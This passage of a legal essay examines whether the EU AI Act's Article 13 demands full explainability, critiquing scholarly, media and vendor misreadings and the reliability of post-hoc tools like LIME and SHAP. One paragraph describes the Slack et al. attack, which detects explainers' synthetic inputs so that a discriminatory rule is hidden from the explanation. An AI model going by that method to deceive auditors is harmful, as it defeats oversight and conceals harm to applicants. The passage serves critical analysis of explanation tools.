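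Schnurr's account is weakest where it infers a legal duty from good policy. Weighing the benefits of an explanation tool against the loss of accuracy makes sense, but Article 13(1) contains no express exception for systems that would become less accurate. If a trained deployer with a good manual still can't interpret the output, the provider has a compliance problem even if the alternatives perform worse. Schnurr's rule works as a starting point for most systems, but a provider would be less safe relying on it to defend a particular one.

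Gyevnar and colleagues, by contrast, read the proposal's instructions for use as requiring explainability before the system runs. They think Article 14 also seems to require explanations after each decision, because it includes a duty to interpret outputs correctly and mentions "interpretation tools and methods".

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "explainability". The same paper earlier defines it as a property of systems whose output comes with an automatically generated explanation. The instructions for use are a manual, not an automatically generated explanation, so requiring them is not an explainability requirement in that sense. By the same definition, a logistic regression isn't explainable on its own, since its weights mean little to a layperson. A duty to make systems explainable in this sense would therefore force even a bank with a simple scorecard to add an explainable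 AI (XAI) tool.

Their argument from Article 14 is stronger, but the final text's softer wording has weakened it. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn against equating algorithmic explainability with legal transparency, so their paper gives little support to the claim that a system's inner workings must be fully explainable.

There is still a good argument that the duty to enable effective oversight can indirectly require some systems to provide information about individual outputs. An overseer has to be able to override a particular output, and general error rates won't show which output is wrong. But this information doesn't always have to be an explanation of the model's reasoning. A warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data could also help an officer decide when to distrust the score.

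### Why post-hoc explanations make a risky legal requirement

An XAI mandate is harder to defend because the methods are unreliable. Schnurr reviews research showing that a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe what the model did, because it often rests on a simpler model that only approximates the original. LIME may also give different, even contradictory, explanations of the same case, partly because it generates its altered copies at random. The loan officer might see the electrician's score attributed to missed payments on Monday and to card debt on Tuesday, even though neither the file nor the network had changed.

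SHAP is generally more robust but takes much more computing power, especially with many inputs. A wrong explanation can also do harm beyond the case it explains. Schnurr cites experiments in which people changed how they made decisions after seeing explanations, including in later cases the explanations did not cover.

Companies can also manipulate these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble real people. In an attack described by Slack and colleagues (2020), the attacker trains a detector to distinguish these inputs from real applicants. The system then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the artificial inputs, so the explanation shows mostly the harmless rule.

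Bordt and colleagues argue that a company often does not need to cheat so openly, because a complex model allows many explanations of the same decision and the company can choose among them. Suppose the electrician would have got the loan with €10,000 more in savings, two more years in business, or a different postcode. All three explanations are true, but a bank that fears a discrimination claim has an obvious reason to mention the savings rather than the postcode.

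They call such a situation adversarial, because the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. They contrast it with cooperative settings, such as a company developing a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to explanations for rejected applicants, under Article 86 or the GDPR. Article 13 governs a relationship that is usually more cooperative, since the software company and the bank both want accurate scores. But the company also wants to make the sale, so it may prefer an explanation tool that makes its product look sensible.

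Supporters of interpretable models may argue that if post-hoc explanations are unreliable, high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read. Schnurr attributes this position to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Bordt and colleagues partly agree, saying that a legislature that wants to leave operators of black boxes no discretion has to forbid black boxes. But readable models do not guarantee understanding either. Schnurr cites a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which some interpretable models did worse than black boxes at helping people understand and anticipate outputs.

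Gyevnar and colleagues find explainability duties in the proposal, but they also consider an incorrect explanation arguably worse than none and want explanations to undergo strict quality control. A bare duty to supply an explanation with every output would not achieve that. The software company could meet it by attaching a LIME chart to each score, even if the chart was wrong or the loan officer could not read it.

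## Who repeats the claim and how the error arises

### The 2018 dispute over the GDPR

People made much the same claim about the GDPR three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In January 2018 Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, tweeted that the regulation was "making deep learning illegal". Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, so he was describing a ban on black-box models. The tweet "started a firestorm", according to *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?*, an article on the data science site KDnuggets.

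Researchers already knew the idea behind the tweet from *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, in which Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision. In a later version, they changed "will" to "may". They thought Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, could prohibit many algorithms then in use, but they did not write that deep learning would become illegal.

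One step in their argument does lead towards full explainability. They reasoned that people can explain an algorithm only if they can articulate and understand the trained model. If so, a right to explanation would rule out most neural networks. But they went on to ask only for an account of how the inputs relate to the predictions, including which inputs matter most. A SHAP list offers roughly that, even for a model nobody can understand.

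In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 mentions such an explanation but is not binding, while the binding text of Article 22 lists human intervention and the chance to state one's view and contest the decision. An earlier draft had included the right, and legislators appear to have left it out on purpose. Wachter and her colleagues argued that people had only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Under that right, a lender would have to say what kinds of data go into its credit scores, but not how much each item counted in one applicant's score.

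Other lawyers disagreed. KDnuggets quotes Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, who pointed to the binding right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and said this was a right to explanation, whatever it is called. In *Rethinking Explainable Machines*, Vogl, Farhangi and Casey (2018) found an "unambiguous" right to explanation in guidance from the data protection authorities that would enforce the GDPR. They thought it might not extend to a complete explanation of each decision.

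The Court of Justice has since gone further than Wachter and colleagues expected. Its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment entitles people to an explanation of how a company reached their particular result. The judgment doesn't make Domingos's claim true, because a right to explanation bans neural networks only if nobody can explain their decisions without tracing the calculation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed avoiding that step with counterfactuals, which tell people what changes to their data would have led to a different result, and the Court suggested that information of this kind might suffice.

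Domingos made a better argument in a blog post, which Synced's *GDPR Explanation vs AI Performance?* (2018) quotes. He would rather be diagnosed by a 90% accurate algorithm that gives no explanation than by an 80% accurate one that does, and he asked why a government should make that choice for everyone. The GDPR does not ban black boxes, though this would be a reasonable objection if it did.

Some people who corrected the tweet also got the law wrong. In *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (31 January 2018), the AI news site Synced concluded that the GDPR would not outlaw deep learning, but also wrote that Article 22 requires a "right to explanation", a phrase that provision does not contain.

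### A business publication and a software vendor

A few documented cases show that similar misreadings of the AI Act exist in journalism, marketing and research, but they can't show how common the misreadings are. The plainest case is perhaps *Beyond the Black Box*, from the business publication Raconteur, apparently published in early 2026. It told companies that all the AI systems they deploy must "explain themselves fully, or they cannot be greenlit", which extends the demand for full explainability beyond high-risk systems to all AI.

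| Raconteur's statement | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| All deployed AI systems must explain themselves fully | Article 13 covers high-risk systems, and deployers must be able to interpret the output |
| Businesses must be able to explain any automated decision to customers and regulators | Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation of some decisions, mostly those based on listed high-risk uses |
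| Fines of up to 7% of turnover make explainability a boardroom risk | The 7% maximum is for prohibited practices; the maximum for breaching Article 13 is 3% for larger companies |

Raconteur also wrongly gave June 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems. EurLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) set the Act's general start date as 2 August 2026, and legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules.

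The article's practical advice doesn't fit its headline claim. Raconteur recommended an "explainability layer" between a company's old software and its AI, and named SHAP and LIME as increasingly standard tools. These tools leave the model itself opaque, so a company could follow all the advice and still have a system that is not fully explainable. Raconteur was more accurate in warning banks and employers that they may have to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. That duty comes from Article 86 and the GDPR, and is not a condition for putting a system on sale.

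McQueen went further in *What the EU's AI Act Means for Business, Risk and Responsibility*, an undated post on the blog of the software vendor Rainbird. McQueen wrote that generative AI and machine learning systems are inherently opaque and therefore violate "a raft of obligations", and that they cannot deliver "the deterministic, rule-based reasoning required by the Act". Such a requirement would ban nearly all machine learning from high-risk uses. Rainbird sells deterministic AI, which the post describes as "uniquely suitable" for those uses.

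The Act does not require high-risk systems to use deterministic or rule-based reasoning, and determinism does not make a system understandable. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, but a trained credit-scoring network normally gives the same application the same score every time. The bank's network in the running example is therefore deterministic, but it is still a black box.

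Elsewhere in the post, McQueen describes the law much more accurately. McQueen's list of duties for high-risk systems includes telling users clearly about a system's capabilities and limitations, which is close to what Article 13 requires, and the post gives the correct maximum fine. McQueen also has a point that people find it hard to supervise a system whose reasoning they can't see. The Act addresses this by requiring measures that make oversight effective, which a provider may be able to supply without replacing the model.

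### Research papers that borrow the wrong duty

Two papers from 2026 treat Article 13 as a right for the people affected by decisions. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, writes that the article requires high-risk systems to justify their decisions well enough for people to understand and contest them. This requirement is closer to an XAI mandate than to full explainability, since the justifications in the study are texts that language models write on request, which need not reflect how a model works internally.

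Veldanda had five language models explain identical decisions about people who differed only in a demographic attribute, mostly signalled by a name, and compared the explanations. Two explanations of the same decision differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B, the most uneven model, and about 13 words for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Such differences could matter to a rejected job applicant who asks for reasons under Article 86, but they do not test compliance with Article 13. A bank's supplier could generate an eloquent letter for every applicant and still breach Article 13 if loan officers could not interpret the scores. Veldanda suggests instead that a company meets the literal requirements of that article once an explanation exists.

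Veldanda cites Recital 48 as the source of a duty to provide "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, but the quoted words come from the GDPR. In the final Act, Recital 48 is about how much weight harm to fundamental rights should carry in classifying a system as high-risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 48*).

Pathak (2026) makes a similar error in *TRACE*, writing that since 2 August 2026 high-risk systems "must explain individual decisions on demand" to regulators or affected individuals. No such duty began on that date, because an amending law that postponed the high-risk obligations had entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Pathak also cites Recital 47 to show that explanations must let people contest decisions, but that recital is about product safety and gives robots and medical diagnostic systems as examples (European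 Commission, *Recital 47*). Recital 72 is the one that accompanies Article 13. It covers what deployers need to understand and does not mention contesting decisions (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Both recital numbers may come from the 2021 proposal, which numbered its recitals differently. The proposal could explain only the numbers, though, because its Article 13 did not require explanations for affected persons either.

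Pathak's main contribution is an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of a system's decisions that no available method explains well enough. Half of each explanation's quality rating depends on how much of the variation in predictions is explained by the eight inputs SHAP ranks as most important. The rest depends on whether SHAP and LIME agree and whether similar cases keep getting similar explanations. In a year-long case study of a bank-transaction fraud detector, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23, so by the end 23% of sampled decisions lacked an adequate explanation.

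Pathak offers this score as evidence of compliance with Article 13(1), but it doesn't measure whether the deployer's staff can interpret an output. Loan officers could misread a chart even if SHAP and LIME agreed on it perfectly. The framework does include a monthly check of whether experts accept the explanations, but Pathak's compliance table links that check to Article 26. The case study is also an odd illustration of the Act, because its auditors applied banking regulation and the system may not be high-risk. Annex III excludes fraud detection from its entry on creditworthiness.

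In the same paper, Pathak correctly paraphrases Article 13 as requiring enough transparency for deployers to interpret outputs, so the mistake is not simply a failure to find the text.

### A proof that the law may be impossible to obey

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, writing that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware". If that were true of Article 13, providers could not lawfully sell some high-risk systems that run on ordinary computers. However, their theorems are not about what Article 13 requires.

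They start from the idea that a trustworthy system ideally gives verifiably correct results, and they translate this into computability. In their main sense, a function is computable if some algorithm can approximate its value to any desired accuracy on an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. They then prove that a rule for sorting inputs into classes is not computable if two of the classes come arbitrarily close to each other.

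The bank's lending policy shows why. Let *r* be an applicant's risk of default, and let

*f*(*r*) = refuse if *r* > 0.2, and approve otherwise.

A computer can receive an arbitrary real number only as a series of increasingly accurate approximations. Suppose *r* is exactly 0.2. After ten decimal places the computer has read 0.2000000000, but a risk very slightly above 0.2 starts with the same digits. Reading more digits never rules out such a risk, so an algorithm that must always be right can never safely answer.

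They also prove that for any training algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is some neural network that the algorithm cannot reconstruct from that many examples of the network's behaviour, whichever examples it receives.

Boche and colleagues call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and note that others are easier to put into practice. Their results also depend on how the problem is described. If inputs have a fixed number of decimal places and stay within bounds, there are finitely many of them, and a computer can in principle store the right answer for each. Much of the data in a loan application already has this form, such as income in whole euros and the number of missed payments. The difficulty returns with continuous physical quantities, which have to be rounded, because no algorithm can check in general whether the rounded problem faithfully represents the original.

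Computability also has little to do with whether people understand a system. The bank's rule of refusing anyone above 20% is not computable for real-valued inputs, although any loan officer can follow it. A neural network's numerical score is computable if the network has the usual components and computable weights, even though nobody can follow how the network produces it. Article 13 does not require guaranteed correctness or computability in this sense. It requires the provider to state the system's expected accuracy, which would make little sense if the law allowed only provably correct systems. Boche and colleagues cite a European Parliament briefing for the Act's content instead of the legal text.

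### The opposite error

Some researchers have underestimated the Act's provisions on explanation. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Chung, Chung and colleagues write that the Act does not refer to explainability and call its silence "deafening". They cite the 2021 proposal and quote its version of Article 13, which has "users" where the final text has "deployers". Their criticism fits that proposal fairly well but not the final Act, which gives some affected persons a right to an explanation in Article 86 and mentions information relevant to explaining outputs in Article 13.

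Chung and colleagues nevertheless expect other laws to make explainability a requirement in practice. They rely mainly on the proposed AI Liability Directive, under which courts could have presumed that an AI system's fault caused a claimant's harm. They advised companies to limit that risk by avoiding black-box models in high-risk uses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so this part of their argument no longer holds.

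### Where the misreadings come from

The error arises partly from vocabulary. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They propose defining transparency as how accessible and understandable a system's internal mechanisms are to people without technical training. Anyone who reads Article 13 with that definition in mind will find something very like full explainability in it. Teodorescu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they note that the Act does not explicitly mention explainable AI (XAI).

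The error also arises when people merge the AI Act with the GDPR. The numbering may add to the confusion, since Article 13 of each law covers transparency, and the GDPR's is one of the provisions that promise people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Combining the GDPR's duty to explain individual decisions with the AI Act's condition for sale produces a rule that nobody may sell a system unless it can explain every decision to everyone, which is much stricter than anything in either law. Raconteur's version of the claim comes close to this.

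Reliance on old drafts explains only part of the error. Chung and colleagues missed Article 86, probably because the 2021 proposal did not contain it. But the central sentence of Article 13 has barely changed since then, so it gave readers of the proposal no more reason to infer a requirement of full explainability than it gives readers of the final Act. Parliament's 2023 amendments, which came close to mandating explainable AI, are a likelier source, but none of these writers quotes them.

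Incentives probably play a part too. If the law requires deterministic reasoning, companies need Rainbird's product. If it requires an explanation of every decision, they need a way to measure explanations, which Pathak and Veldanda both offer. Chung and colleagues complained in 2024 that the coming laws had already prompted companies to market "half-baked" XAI products. This doesn't prove that anyone misread the law on purpose. People who oppose regulation can also use the strict reading, as Domingos did with the GDPR, because a law that bans the most accurate models is easier to attack than one that requires a good manual.
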